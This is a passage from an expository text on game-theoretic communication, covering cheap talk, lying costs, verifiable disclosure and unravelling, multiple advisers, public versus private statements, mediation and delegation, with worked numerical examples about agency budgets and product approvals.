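Suppose he divides the manufacturer's products into blocks of 1,000 and allows 600 passes and 400 failures in each. After 600 passes in a block, he treats every remaining message as a failure, and after 400 failures, he treats every remaining message as a pass. She then gets exactly 600 approvals per block whatever she says. Lying about an unsafe product only uses up a pass she could have used for another product, so she may as well follow the rule of passing all safe products and 3/7 of the unsafe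 ones.

She then gets the full persuasion payoff of 0.6 without any power to commit. Jain proves that this is possible for every sender with state-independent preferences if both players are patient enough. Other senders recover only part of the value of commitment. They face a limit that Lin and Liu studied in 2024, in a model where the sender can change what she says in each state as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same.

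How much the receiver gains depends on the quota. With 300 passes per 1,000 products, the manufacturer can use them all on safe products, and the receiver gets everything he could want. Similarly, if the think tank may recommend each reform half the time, honest advice is an equilibrium and the think tank's payoff averages 1.5. If it may recommend reform 2 two-thirds of the time, it gets its maximum of 5/3, but the lawmaker learns less. In both examples, the receiver must know how common each state is to set the right quota.

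A weakness of Jain's result is that, near the end of a block, the receiver may have to approve a product that the manufacturer has just told him is unsafe, because she has used up her failures. Random variation alone would make him override about 12 messages in a typical block of 1,000. The share shrinks as blocks get longer, and Jain uses a definition of equilibrium that allows small losses like this. The quota fails under a stricter definition that requires the receiver to take his best action every time. Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos showed in 2022 that, under this definition, repetition without feedback does not benefit a sender with state-independent preferences.

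The manufacturer's incentives can also weaken a quota, because it controls how many products she passes but not which ones. If a safe product is worth slightly more to her than an unsafe one, she will pass the safe ones first. But if unsafe products are more profitable, she will pass those first. She may also favour some products for commercial reasons unrelated to safety, and then her passes will reflect those preferences instead.

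When the state tends to persist from one round to the next, the receiver can sometimes do better by also counting how often one message follows another. In one of Jain's examples, this gives him an average payoff of 7/3, compared with at most 2 from counting single messages.

### When a reputation is not enough

In a simple case, we can easily work out how much future business it takes to keep the manufacturer honest. She brings one product a year to the receiver, 30% of her products are safe, and each approval is worth 1 to her. She values next year's income at 95% of this year's. The receiver learns the truth about each product he approves before the next one arrives. He believes her until he catches her in a lie, and never again.

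If she stays honest, her future approvals are worth 0.3 × (0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 5.7 to her. If she lies about an unsafe product, she gains 1 now but loses the 5.7, so she tells the truth.

That changes if decisions are rare enough. With one product every five years, her future approvals are worth about 1.03, which is barely enough to keep her honest. With one every six years, they are worth 0.83, so she lies.

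The result also changes if the truth often stays hidden. Suppose again that there is one product a year, but the receiver discovers a lie only some of the time. The sender's expected loss from lying is 5.7 times the chance of discovery, so she lies if that chance is below about 18%.

Late discovery has a similar effect, because she can keep lying until she is caught. If it takes seven years for the first lie to come out, she can win seven approvals in a row, which are worth about 6.0 to her, more than the 5.7 she would get by staying honest. A receiver who counted her messages might catch her sooner, since an honest manufacturer would have seven safe products in a row only about once in 4,600 tries.

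The receiver's threat never to believe the sender again may not be credible either, because carrying it out would hurt him too. He would lose the chance to approve her safe products. If both would prefer a fresh start after a lie, she has less to fear from being caught.

Finally, a single decision can outweigh everything that comes after it. If one approval is worth more than 5.7 ordinary ones, the manufacturer will lie to get it, even if the receiver will certainly find out a year later, so he should not take her word for that product. Her perfect record on ordinary products is no evidence that she is honest about this one, because a manufacturer who planned to lie about the big one would have been honest about the ordinary ones too.

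## Costs of lying and evidence that can be partly checked

A lie that damages the sender's reputation harms her later, when others trust her less. Many lies also burden the sender more directly. A manager who inflates her profits has to spend time making the false figures agree with each other, a taxpayer who understates her income risks a fine, and many people dislike lying, as experiments described in a later section show. When lying burdens the sender more than telling the truth does, her messages are no longer cheap talk, and even a modest extra burden lets a biased sender convey far more.

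### Everyone exaggerates and nobody is fooled

Keep the sender's aims as they were, but let her lose k(m − t)² when she reports m in state t. The number k measures how expensive lying is, and her payoff is now

−(a − t − b)² − k(m − t)²

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, study this kind of game on a scale with no upper limit. The simplest case has no lower limit either. Suppose every sender overstates by the same amount, c. The receiver knows this and subtracts c, so a report of m gets her the action m − c. In state t, she therefore chooses m to minimise

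(m − c − t − b)² + k(m − t)²

At her best report, a small change in m makes no difference, which means that

(m − c − t − b) + k(m − t) = 0

Overstating by c is an equilibrium if m = t + c solves this equation. Substituting gives −b + kc = 0, so

c = b/k

With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, every sender overstates by 0.10. In state 0.60 she reports 0.70, and the receiver subtracts 0.10 and chooses 0.60, although she would prefer 0.65. If she reported 0.71, he would choose 0.61. Her loss from the action would fall from 0.0025 to 0.0016, but her lying cost would rise by more, from 0.0050 to about 0.0061. Honesty would be even worse for her. If she reported 0.60, he would still subtract 0.10 and choose 0.50, and her total loss would be 0.0225 instead of 0.0075.

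In the cheap-talk model, the receiver couldn't correct a message by subtracting the sender's bias, because the sender could always exaggerate a bit more without penalty. Here each extra bit of exaggeration adds a larger penalty than the one before, so the sender stops at a level the receiver can work out.

The sender's total cost of lying is k(b/k)², or b²/k, which rises as k falls. At k = 0.5 it is 0.005. At k = 0.05 she overstates by a whole unit, and the total is 0.05. The receiver learns the exact state in both cases, so the sender would prefer a higher k.

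If the scale starts at 0, a sender in state 0 reports honestly, because the receiver can't believe the state is any lower than that. In Kartik and colleagues' solution for this case, the overstatement grows towards b/k as the state rises. With the same numbers, it reaches 0.05 at a state of about 0.02 and 0.09 at about 0.14.

### Running out of numbers

If reports can't go above 1, a sender in state 0.95 can't report 1.05. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, proves that full revelation is then impossible, however high the lying cost. In the equilibria he focuses on, senders in low states overstate in a way that still reveals their state, while those in the highest states all claim the maximum.

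In the budget example with k = 0.5, an agency whose project needs $6 million asks for about $7.5 million and gets $6 million, compared with $4.5 million under cheap talk. In Kartik's formulas, the cut-off is about $13.2 million. Every agency that needs more than that asks for the full $15 million and gets about $14.1 million.

The legislature's loss falls by about 99%, from 0.0159 to about 0.00015. The agency's expected loss before it learns its needs also falls, from 0.0184 under cheap talk to about 0.007, including the cost of lying. More than half of that 0.007 is the cost of exaggerations that deceive nobody.

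Lying costs also let messages convey something at larger biases. Cheap talk conveys nothing once the bias reaches 1/4, but Kartik shows that with lying costs, messages are informative as long as the bias is below k + 1/4, which is 0.75 here. If k is at least 1/4 and the bias is below 3/16, the receiver does better by interpreting the sender's reports than by letting her choose the action. With cheap talk, he would do better to let her choose whenever talk could tell him anything.

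At the other extreme, when lying costs almost nothing, every sender may claim the maximum. Information can still get through if the sender can add a second message that has no lying cost. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) gives the example of a sales agent who submits a formal forecast, which takes work to falsify, and adds a remark such as "I hope I haven't over-forecasted as usual." With a bias of 0.05 and k below about 0.0022, all senders can submit the same maximal forecast and use their remarks to indicate one of the three intervals from the cheap-talk model, so an outsider who saw only the forecasts would wrongly conclude that the receiver had learned nothing.

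### Readers who take the number literally

So far, the receiver has known exactly how much to subtract from the sender's report. A receiver who instead takes a report of 0.70 literally when the state is 0.60 chooses 0.70, which is higher than even the sender wants.

Kartik and colleagues show that such receivers can cause exaggeration by themselves, even when lying is free. Consider a financial analyst who writes for a whole market and cares about its average response. A fraction α of her readers believe whatever number she prints, and the rest see through her. She overstates by b/α, and the average response is

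α(t + b/α) + (1 − α)t = t + b

This is exactly what she wants. Her overstatement harms her credulous readers but not her sophisticated ones. The rarer credulous readers are, the further she has to mislead each of them to move the average. If one reader in ten is credulous and b is 0.05, she overstates by 0.5.

She does worse if she faces one receiver who is credulous with probability α. On a scale without limits she again overstates by b/α, but now a credulous receiver goes 0.45 further than she would like in this example. The risk of being believed acts as her lying cost. Her expected loss is b²(1/α − 1), or 0.0225, which is nine times what she would lose if the receiver knew the state. This can happen even if the receiver is not credulous, as long as she thinks he might be.

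A bank that advises investors on a company's shares may also earn fees from that company. In the cheap-talk model, the bank would choose to separate its analysts from its deal-makers, because the conflict of interest only makes its advice less informative. A bank with credulous clients profits from misleading them and may not separate the two unless the law requires it. Kartik and colleagues point out that such a law would protect credulous investors without harming sophisticated ones.

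### Checking a few reports

Random audits are one source of lying costs. Suppose the receiver later checks a fraction p of reports and fines the sender f times the square of any misstatement. The sender's expected fine is pf(m − t)², so k = pf. Checking one report in ten with f = 5 gives k = 0.5, the same as checking every report with f = 0.5. The auditor would find almost every report false, but a sophisticated receiver would rarely have been misled.

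The shape of the fine matters as much as its size. A fine that grows with the square of the lie is close to zero for very small lies, so the sender always gains by exaggerating a little. A flat fine, with the same expected value for any lie, can prevent this. If the receiver believes her reports, the most she can gain by lying is b², or 0.0025, so an expected fine of that size is enough to keep her honest, and she never pays it. Under the graduated fine, a typical sender still exaggerates and loses 0.005.

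Auditing works only if the auditor can tell a small lie from an honest mistake. If he lets errors of up to 0.02 pass, the sender will overstate by 0.02 every time, and the receiver will have to subtract that amount.

Checks made before the decision can help even without a fine. The manufacturer in the earlier example has 40 safe products in 100 and calls all 100 safe. If the receiver exposes half of her false claims before he decides, the 40 true claims remain, along with 30 false ones. This is the same mix as if she had committed to calling only half of her unsafe products safe, so he approves all 70.

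The sender gains from these checks because she would get no approvals without them. She does best when the receiver detects one lie in three, since 40 false claims then survive and she gets 80 approvals. He gains nothing at that rate because the benefit of approving 40 safe products equals the harm of approving 40 unsafe ones. If he exposes fewer than a third of her lies, he can't rely on the surviving claims and refuses everything. If he exposes all her lies, he approves only the 40 safe products.

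### Why silence can give the answer away

Suppose now that every false claim is certain to be caught, but the sender may still be vague or say nothing. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) argues that she will reveal everything anyway. In his example, a seller has a box containing anywhere from 0 to 100 apples. If she says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because with seven she would have said "at least seven". If she says nothing, he concludes that the box is empty.

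Economists call this unravelling. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers pay the quality they expect. If every seller kept quiet, the price would be 0.5, so sellers with quality above 0.5 would prove it. The average quality of the silent sellers would then drop to 0.25, so those above 0.25 would prove theirs too. The average keeps halving until only the worst seller has nothing to gain by proving their quality.

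The argument relies on five premises:

1. The seller knows the quality, and the buyer knows that she knows it.
2. She can prove any true claim about it, including the exact figure, and cannot get away with a false one.
3. Proof costs nothing.
4. Any improvement in the buyer's opinion is worth something to her.
5. The buyer notices what she leaves out and assumes the worst.

Evidence that can be checked can inform the receiver even when the two parties have no interest in common. The manufacturer who wants approval whether or not her product is safe had no influence under cheap talk. If she can prove that her safe products are safe, she will, and the receiver can refuse the rest. He can confidently conclude that a product is unsafe when she offers no proof, because he knows she always wants approval.

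Kartik shows how lying costs connect the two results for a sender who always wants to seem as good as possible. She can stay silent without incurring a lying cost, but the receiver takes silence as the worst possible news. When k, the scale of the lying cost, is very large, she tells almost the exact truth. When k is close to zero, she claims the maximum in every state, so the receiver learns nothing.

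### What stops the unravelling

A seller with poor results can stay silent and be mistaken for a seller who has no results. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure what the sender knows, as with a witness who may have forgotten something or be concealing it.

A small amount of doubt goes a long way. Suppose 90% of sellers have proof of their quality, the other 10% have none, and buyers can't tell which is which. A seller with proof stays silent if her quality, x, is below what buyers expect of a silent seller. At the cut-off, the two are equal:

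x = (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × x × x/2) / (0.1 + 0.9x)

The solution is a cut-off of about 0.24, so almost a quarter of the sellers who have proof withhold it, even though only one seller in ten has none. If half of the sellers have no proof, the cut-off rises to about 0.41.

Cost has a similar effect. If proof costs 0.1, a seller at the cut-off x gets the same from proving her quality, x − 0.1, as from staying silent, x/2, so the cut-off is 0.2. The difficulty may be in explaining the evidence rather than producing it. Grossman mentions a doctor who could convince a patient of his contribution to the study of ulcers only by taking the patient through medical school. The doctor could claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, but nobody can check what "best" means. When quality is too hard to describe but failure is easy to see, as with a car that breaks down, Grossman's seller offers a full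 warranty, and buyers take anything less as a bad sign.

Approval decisions create another difficulty, because a seller who already has approval gains nothing from raising the receiver's opinion further. Suppose the receiver approves a product if he expects its quality to be at least 0.6. All sellers above 0.2 could prove only that their quality is at least 0.2. Their average quality is 0.6, so he would approve all of them, and none would have a reason to prove more. He would approve 80% of products when only 40% deserve it, and would gain nothing on average.

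This is an equilibrium, but so is the unravelled outcome, in which he takes "at least 0.2" to mean exactly 0.2 and refuses. The availability of proof doesn't determine which one occurs. A receiver who decides between yes and no therefore needs to insist on proof that the product meets his own threshold, and should treat any weaker claim as a failure even if it is true.

### Proof in the wrong direction

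Often a sender can prove only one side of a claim. Sobel compares a sender who can prove that the state is no lower than its true value with one who can prove that it is no higher. If the sender is biased upwards, the first kind of proof leads to full revelation. The second creates no new equilibria, although it rules out some uninformative ones.

In the budget example, suppose an agency that needs $6 million can prove that it needs at least that much. The legislature grants $6 million, and agencies that need less can't prove the same claim. Every agency proves as much as it can, and the legislature's loss falls from 0.0159 to zero.

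If the agency can prove only that it needs at most $6 million, an agency that needs $5.5 million can prove that too, and would like the legislature to think it needs $6 million. Only agencies that need more than $6 million can't make the claim, and the legislature wasn't worried about them. The best equilibrium is still the one with three intervals.

So evidence helps when it rules out the lie that the sender has a motive to tell. A pianist at an audition wants to seem better than she is, but she can't play better than she is able to, so her playing is good evidence of her skill. A conscript who hopes to fail his fitness test wants to seem less fit than he is, and running slowly doesn't prove that he can't run faster.

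### Proof of some parts only

The evidence may also cover only part of what matters. Suppose a project's cost consists of equipment and labour, which are independent and each equally likely to be any amount up to $7.5 million. The agency can prove the equipment cost with invoices, but the legislature has only the agency's word for the labour cost.

The agency still wants $750,000 too much, and all of its exaggeration now goes into the labour estimate. That is a tenth of the range for labour, whereas it was a twentieth of the range for the whole budget. Three intervals are possible only if the bias is below a twelfth of the range, so the agency can now make just two credible statements about labour:

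| What the agency conveys | What the legislature grants for labour |
|---|---|
| Labour costs less than $2.25 million | $1.125 million |
| Labour costs more than $2.25 million | $4.875 million |

The invoices reduce the legislature's uncertainty about the total, but they don't make the agency more believable about the rest. If labour could vary by only $3 million, a bias of $750,000 would be a quarter of the range, and talk about labour would convey nothing. The legislature would have to guess, but the narrower range would limit its losses from a wrong guess. An honest record on the invoices shouldn't reassure the legislature about labour, because any agency would be honest about costs the legislature can check.

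### Genuine results from an unknown total

A sender can mislead with true evidence by leaving some of it out. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) models a salesman who has a fixed number of facts about his product. He can report or conceal each fact but can't falsify any, perhaps because the buyer can see a demonstration or because the law forbids false advertising. If the buyer can detect any omission, he assumes that the missing facts are very bad, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Otherwise, the salesman can report the favourable facts and withhold the rest.

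How much this matters depends on what the receiver knows about how many tests were run. Suppose 40% of products are safe, a safe product passes any given test 80% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 40% of the time. The manufacturer presents three genuine passes.

| What the receiver knows | Probability that the product is safe |
|---|---|
| She ran three tests | 84% |
| She ran ten and had room to show only three | 44% |
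| She ran ten and would have shown every pass | 0.2% |

In the first case, each pass doubles the odds that the product is safe. In the second, the passes are almost no evidence of safety, because 83% of unsafe products would also pass at least three of ten tests. In the third, the seven missing results must all be failures. The certificates are the same in all three cases, so checking them more carefully would not help him tell which case he is in.

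If he doesn't know how many tests she ran, she may even hide good results. Suppose he thinks she ran either three or ten. Showing a fourth pass would prove that she ran ten and suggest that the other six were failures, which would lower his estimate to about 1%. She would do better to show only three passes, so that he can't tell how many tests she ran. If seven of ten tests were passes, she could safely show all seven, since he would then put the probability at 76%.

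In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) show that selective disclosure can benefit the receiver as well as the sender. They study firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each consumer or voter. The effects depend partly on whether people realise that the sender has collected data about them, and on how much competition the sender faces.

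A receiver who wants to know about failed tests needs a list of tests that was written before the results were known. Registering clinical trials in advance provides such a list, so readers can see when a registered trial has no published result. The list leaves out unregistered trials, however, so a manufacturer who can run private trials first will register the tests she already expects to pass.

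## Second advisers, second audiences, mediators and delegation

A legislature that cannot check the agency's figures or penalise false ones can still consult a second adviser, have the agency address another audience at the same time, use a mediator, or let the agency set its own budget. With a bias of 0.05, cheap talk alone leaves the legislature with a loss of 0.0159, equivalent to a typical error of about $1.9 million in a budget of up to $15 million. A mediator reduces that loss by less than 1%, while letting the agency decide reduces it by more than four fifths.

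### Playing two advisers off against each other

Suppose a second agency also knows what the project needs and wants $750,000 more than that. The two agencies report separately, and the legislature grants the lower figure. If the other agency is honest, asking for more than the project needs doesn't change the grant, and asking for less moves the grant even further below what the agency wants. Both therefore tell the truth, and the legislature's loss is zero. This works however large the biases are, as long as they are in the same direction.

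If the second adviser is a treasury that wants to spend $750,000 less than the legislature does, the rule fails, because the treasury would understate the need. The legislature now has to answer a disagreement with a grant that neither adviser would lie to get. Say the agency reports $6.5 million and the treasury reports $6 million:

- If the need is $6.5 million and the treasury lied, it wanted $5.75 million, so it prefers any grant between $5 million and $6.5 million to the result of honesty.
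- If the need is $6 million and the agency lied, it wanted $6.75 million, so it prefers any grant between $6 million and $7.5 million.

A grant of $5 million lies outside both ranges. If the legislature grants $5 million after this disagreement, and handles other disagreements the same way, neither adviser gains by lying.

Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) give the general condition. For every pair of conflicting reports, the receiver must have an action that some belief would justify and that neither sender would have lied to get. When two senders are biased by the same amount in opposite directions, this condition holds for any bias up to 1/4. Beyond that, the actions that one sender or the other would lie to get can cover the whole scale, which leaves no action to punish with. Below the limit, the size of the bias doesn't affect how much the receiver can learn, whereas with a single sender every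 increase in bias reduces it.

### What to believe after a disagreement

The legislature will grant $5 million only if it believes the project needs about that much, which neither adviser has suggested. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, objects that full revelation on a single scale depends on implausible beliefs like this. Bayes' rule allows them because the two reports never differ in equilibrium.

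His test is to suppose that each adviser has a tiny chance of observing a random state instead of the true one. Disagreements can then happen by accident, so the legislature can use Bayes' rule to interpret them. If two equally error-prone advisers report $6 million and $6.5 million, the legislature should think the two figures equally likely and grant $6.25 million. But then an agency whose project needs $6 million can report $7.5 million while the other adviser reports $6 million, and get the $6.75 million it wants. Honest reporting therefore breaks down, however rare the errors are. The lower-figure rule fails for the same reason.

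Wolitzky notes that no fully revealing equilibrium on a single scale passes the test if the biases are large enough. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires equilibria to survive a broad class of beliefs about the advisers' errors. Under this requirement, the advisers can reveal only which interval contains the true value, as a single sender does, even on a very long scale. The receiver does best to consult advisers with small, opposite biases.

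A second adviser can still help a good deal. Suppose the agency and the treasury each choose among three statements:

| The agency says the need is | The treasury says the need is |
|---|---|
| below $0.6 million | below $10.8 million |
| between $0.6 million and $4.2 million | between $10.8 million and $14.4 million |
| above $4.2 million | above $14.4 million |

Together, the agency and the treasury divide the scale into five intervals, and the legislature grants $0.3 million, $2.4 million, $7.5 million, $12.6 million or $14.7 million. Each adviser gives detail only where it has little temptation to lie, so the agency is precise about small needs and the treasury about large ones. As before, the adviser who reports a boundary is indifferent there between the grants on either side. When the need is $4.2 million, for example, the agency wants $4.95 million, halfway between $2.4 million and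 $7.5 million.

This arrangement passes the test with equal errors. If the agency says "between $0.6 million and $4.2 million" and the treasury says "between $10.8 million and $14.4 million", the legislature averages the two possibilities and grants $7.5 million. When the need is $3 million, the treasury would not lie to create this conflict, because the lie would raise the grant. Nor would the agency when the need is $12 million, because its lie would lower the grant. The legislature's loss is 0.0094, about 41% less than with the agency alone.

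Two agencies with the same upward bias could not improve on one in this way. Whichever agency reports a boundary, the interval above it must be $3 million longer than the one below, so there can still be at most three intervals.

### Advisers who agree on a story

Collusion is also a danger when advisers share a bias. Under the lower-figure rule, two agencies that each add $750,000 to the true need both get exactly what they want. They hardly need to conspire, because once one exaggerates, the other would only lose money by reporting honestly. If they do coordinate their reports, the legislature in effect hears only one sender.

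No lie benefits both the agency and the treasury, because any change in the grant that pleases one hurts the other. Side payments could make a joint lie worthwhile if one of them cares more about the grant. If the agency cares three times as much as the treasury does, it can afford to pay the treasury to join it in overstating the need by $375,000.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules*, similarly compare committees whose proposals the legislature is free to amend. A committee with divided interests can achieve full efficiency, but every equilibrium with a like-minded committee is inefficient.

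Battaglini's objection is much weaker when the state has two dimensions. Suppose a project has a cost and a completion date. The agency wants too much money but is impartial about the date, while a contractor wants too much time but is impartial about the money. The legislature can ask the agency only about the date and the contractor only about the cost. Neither has a reason to lie, and their reports cannot contradict each other. Battaglini shows that such a division of questions exists for almost any pair of biases, provided every combination of cost and date is possible. If large costs rule out early dates, one adviser's report limits what the other can claim, and the incentive to lie returns.

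In the laboratory, Lai, Lim and Wang found that subjects played a fully revealing equilibrium less often when it relied on implausible beliefs.

### Speaking in front of a second listener

A sender may want to tell different people different things. In 1989 Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons compared private messages to two listeners with one public statement that both hear. In their model there are two states, each listener has two possible actions, and the sender's payoff is the sum of what she gets from each listener. Blume and colleagues list the five cases that can arise, according to where honesty is possible:

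| Case | In private, with each listener | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | With both | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | With one only | Yes |
| Mutual discipline | With neither | Yes |
| Subversion | With one only | No |
| No communication | With neither | No |

A sender can be honest with a listener in private only if, in each state, telling the truth leaves her at least as well off with that listener as lying would. When she addresses all the listeners in public, only the sum of her payoffs from them has to favour the truth. She can therefore be honest in public whenever she can be honest with each listener in private, but the reverse is not always true.

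The manufacturer can illustrate one-sided discipline. Suppose she gains 2 from the regulator's approval whether or not her product is safe, so her private messages to him are uninformative. Her engineers will redesign the product if she tells them it is unsafe, and she gains 3 when they act on the truth. If she makes one statement to both, calling an unsafe product safe gains her 2 from the regulator but loses her the 3 from the engineers. She therefore tells the truth, and the regulator learns it too.

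If the engineers' work is worth only 1 to her, lying gains her 2 and loses her 1. In this case, called subversion, no one can learn anything from her public statement, although she would have told the engineers the truth in private. A rule that gives the regulator copies of her messages to the engineers would turn private talk into public talk. He would learn whether the product is safe in the first case, but in the second he would learn nothing and the engineers would lose information they used to have.

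Mutual discipline requires that the sender be tempted to mislead the two audiences in opposite directions. Suppose a company wants its investors to think it had a good year and its union to think it had a bad one. Compared with lying, telling the truth in a good year gains the company 3 from investors and costs it 2 in wages. Telling the truth in a bad year costs it 1 in lost investment and saves it 2 in wages. In private, the company would tell investors that the year was good and the union that it was bad, whichever was true. If it makes one public statement to both, it does better by 1 in either year by telling the truth.

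Maria Goltsman and Gregory Pavlov extended the question to a continuous scale, where only the average bias matters for a public statement. Suppose the agency advises two cities that are planning the same project. If both knew the need, the first would spend $750,000 less than the agency wants and the second $750,000 more. In private, the agency would overstate the need to the first city and understate it to the second, and each city would lose 0.0159 from imperfect information. In public, overstating the need by $750,000 would correct the first city's spending but push the second city's to $1.5 million above what the agency wants. Because the average bias is zero, the agency tells the truth in public, and both cities' losses disappear.

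The second listener does not always benefit from a public statement. If the second city wants exactly what the agency wants, the agency tells it the whole truth in private. In public, the agency's average bias is 0.025, which allows four intervals and leaves each city with a loss of 0.0083. The first city's loss therefore falls from 0.0159, the second city's rises from zero, and the combined loss rises slightly to 0.0167. Blume and colleagues note that a mixture of public and private messages often does better than either alone.

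In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov found experimentally that adding a listener changed what senders conveyed in the way the theory predicts.

### Why a mediator may add noise

A mediator hears the sender's report and recommends an action, which the receiver is free to ignore. The mediator can help by sometimes making his recommendation at random. If he only passed on the report or left out details, he would add nothing, because the sender could do that herself.

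Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, work out how much this can achieve with squared losses and a uniform state. Their proof combines two conditions. The sender must have no reason to misreport, which determines how her expected payoff changes as the state rises. The receiver must be willing to follow each recommendation, so it must equal the average state given that recommendation. Together these conditions give

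receiver's loss = b(1 − b)/3 + L₀/3

where L₀ is the sender's expected loss in state 0. Since L₀ cannot be negative, no mediator can bring the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3. With a bias of 0.05, that is 0.0158.

The formula also applies to plain talk without a mediator. In the equilibrium with three statements, an agency whose project needs no money wants $750,000 and gets $1 million. On the scale from 0 to 1, that gap is 1/60, so L₀, its square, is about 0.00028. A mediator can reduce the legislature's loss by at most a third of L₀, which is 0.6% of the loss. That would lower the legislature's typical error of $1.89 million by about $5,500.

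The mediator can save that much only if an agency that needs nothing gets exactly the $750,000 it wants. He can arrange this by adding a fourth statement, "less than $214,000", and recommending $750,000 whenever he hears it. In about one case in 740, he also recommends $750,000 regardless of what the agency reported. The legislature knows that some of these recommendations concern much larger projects, and it follows them because the average need behind them is exactly $750,000. Without the random recommendations, the fourth statement would bring a grant of about $107,000, and no agency would make it. Andreas Blume, Oliver Board and Kohei Kawamura proposed this rule in 2007 as a model of messages that sometimes get lost, and Goltsman and colleagues later proved that no mediator can do better.

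With a bias of up to 1/8, the two parties can do as well without a mediator if they talk in two rounds. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan constructed the two-round equilibrium in 2004, and Goltsman and colleagues later proved that it matches the best mediator. In the budget example, the agency first says whether it needs more than $6 million. If it needs less, it also says whether the need is below $1.5 million, and it gets $750,000 or $3.75 million. If it needs more, a lottery decides what happens next:

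- With probability 5/8, the conversation ends and the legislature grants $10.5 million.
- With probability 3/8, the agency also says whether it needs more than $9 million, and it gets $7.5 million or $12 million.

An agency that needs slightly less than $6 million would claim to need more if it were sure of getting $7.5 million, but the risk of getting $10.5 million deters it from exaggerating. The two sides can run the lottery themselves. Each names a number from 0 to 99 at the same moment, and they use the last two digits of the sum. If one side picks at random, the other cannot influence the result.

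Mediation matters more when the conflict is larger. With a bias of 1/4, plain talk conveys nothing and the receiver's loss is 0.0833, but a mediator can reduce it to 0.0625. A mediator can convey some information for any bias below 1/2. Goltsman and colleagues prove that for biases between 1/8 and 1/2, no conversation with a fixed number of rounds can do as well as a mediator.

Blurring the sender's information can help far more than blurring her messages. Suppose the agency learns only which of ten equal bands, each $1.5 million wide, contains the true need. As with evenly spaced states, it has no reason to lie, because the width of each band is twice its bias. The legislature's loss falls to 0.0008, and the agency's falls from 0.0184 to 0.0033. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, also find cases in which a fully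 informed sender would gain from knowing less. The difficulty is keeping the sender from learning more, because an agency that privately learned the exact figure would start to exaggerate.

### Letting the sender decide

The legislature could also let the agency set its own budget. The agency would take $750,000 too much every time, so the legislature's loss would be b², or 0.0025. That is less than a sixth of its loss from plain talk, because the agency would use everything it knows.

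A cap helps slightly. If the agency may choose any budget up to 1 − b, or $14.25 million, it gets its way whenever the need is below $13.5 million. Above that, it takes $14.25 million, which is also the average need in that range, so the legislature could not choose a better single figure. The loss is

b² − 4b³/3 ≈ 0.0023

Goltsman and colleagues prove that no other binding rule does better, even one that uses lotteries. A rule that gave the agency slightly less than it wanted at low levels of need would have to make higher requests riskier to stop the agency from exaggerating. At this bias, the added risk would hurt the legislature at least ten times as much as the smaller grants would help it.

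The table compares the arrangements at a bias of 0.05. For the second listener, it gives the loss of the first city.

| Arrangement | Receiver's loss | Typical error | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain talk | 0.0159 | $1.89 million | The most informative equilibrium |
| Mediator, or two rounds of talk | 0.0158 | $1.89 million | A lottery that neither side can rig |
| Second adviser with the opposite bias | 0.0094 | $1.46 million | No side payments |
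| Public statement, second city agrees with the agency | 0.0083 | $1.37 million | No private channel |
| Sender decides | 0.0025 | $0.75 million | A binding promise not to interfere |
| Sender decides, up to a cap | 0.0023 | $0.72 million | The same promise |
| Sender learns only the band | 0.0008 | $0.43 million | Control over what she can find out |
| Two advisers, any disagreement punished | 0 | 0 | Implausible beliefs |
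| Public statement, second city has the opposite bias | 0 | 0 | No private channel |

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, concludes that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the model with squared losses and a uniform state, the principal does better by delegating than by relying on cheap talk whenever cheap talk could convey any information. As the bias shrinks, the principal's loss from delegating falls much faster than the loss from relying on cheap talk.

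The legislature's loss from delegating doesn't depend on how much it knows, so delegation makes sense only when the legislature is uncertain enough about the need. If the agency's bias is $750,000, delegating without a cap is better only if the need could vary by more than about $2.6 million. If the range is narrower, the legislature does better to grant the average amount needed.

An intermediary sometimes helps when the conflict is large. With a bias of 0.28, talk conveys nothing and the receiver loses 0.083, while he loses 0.078 if he delegates fully to the sender. If he instead delegates to an intermediary with half that bias, the sender can tell the intermediary which of two intervals contains the state, and the receiver's loss falls to 0.060. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds that an intermediary biased in the opposite direction can make communication better than delegation,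 because he garbles the message in his own interest.

### Why a receiver may refuse to delegate

Delegation requires the receiver to accept decisions that he knows are wrong. An agency that chooses $6.75 million reveals that it needs $6 million, and the legislature will want to cut the budget to that amount. If the agency expects the cut, it will ask for more, and its request becomes cheap talk again.

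Dessein finds that delegating a decision but keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than delegating without one, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An agent who fears a veto has to consider what the principal will accept, so her choice no longer simply follows what she knows.

*Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2021) models hierarchies in which everyone enjoys making decisions and nobody can commit to delegating them. In this model, superiors may keep decisions that a better-informed subordinate should make.

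The receiver may not know how biased the sender is. His expected loss from uncapped delegation is the average of the squared bias, so a small chance of a large bias can account for most of that loss. If the bias is 0.05 in 95 cases out of 100 and 0.6 in the other five, his expected loss is 0.0204, about eight times what it would be if the bias were always 0.05.

Delegation works only if the sender wants roughly what the receiver would want if he knew the truth. The manufacturer who always wants approval would approve everything. If 40 of 100 products are safe, the receiver would gain 40 and lose 60, but he would break even by refusing them all. A cap cannot help him, because there is no decision between approval and refusal that he could limit her to.

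## How people and language models communicate in practice

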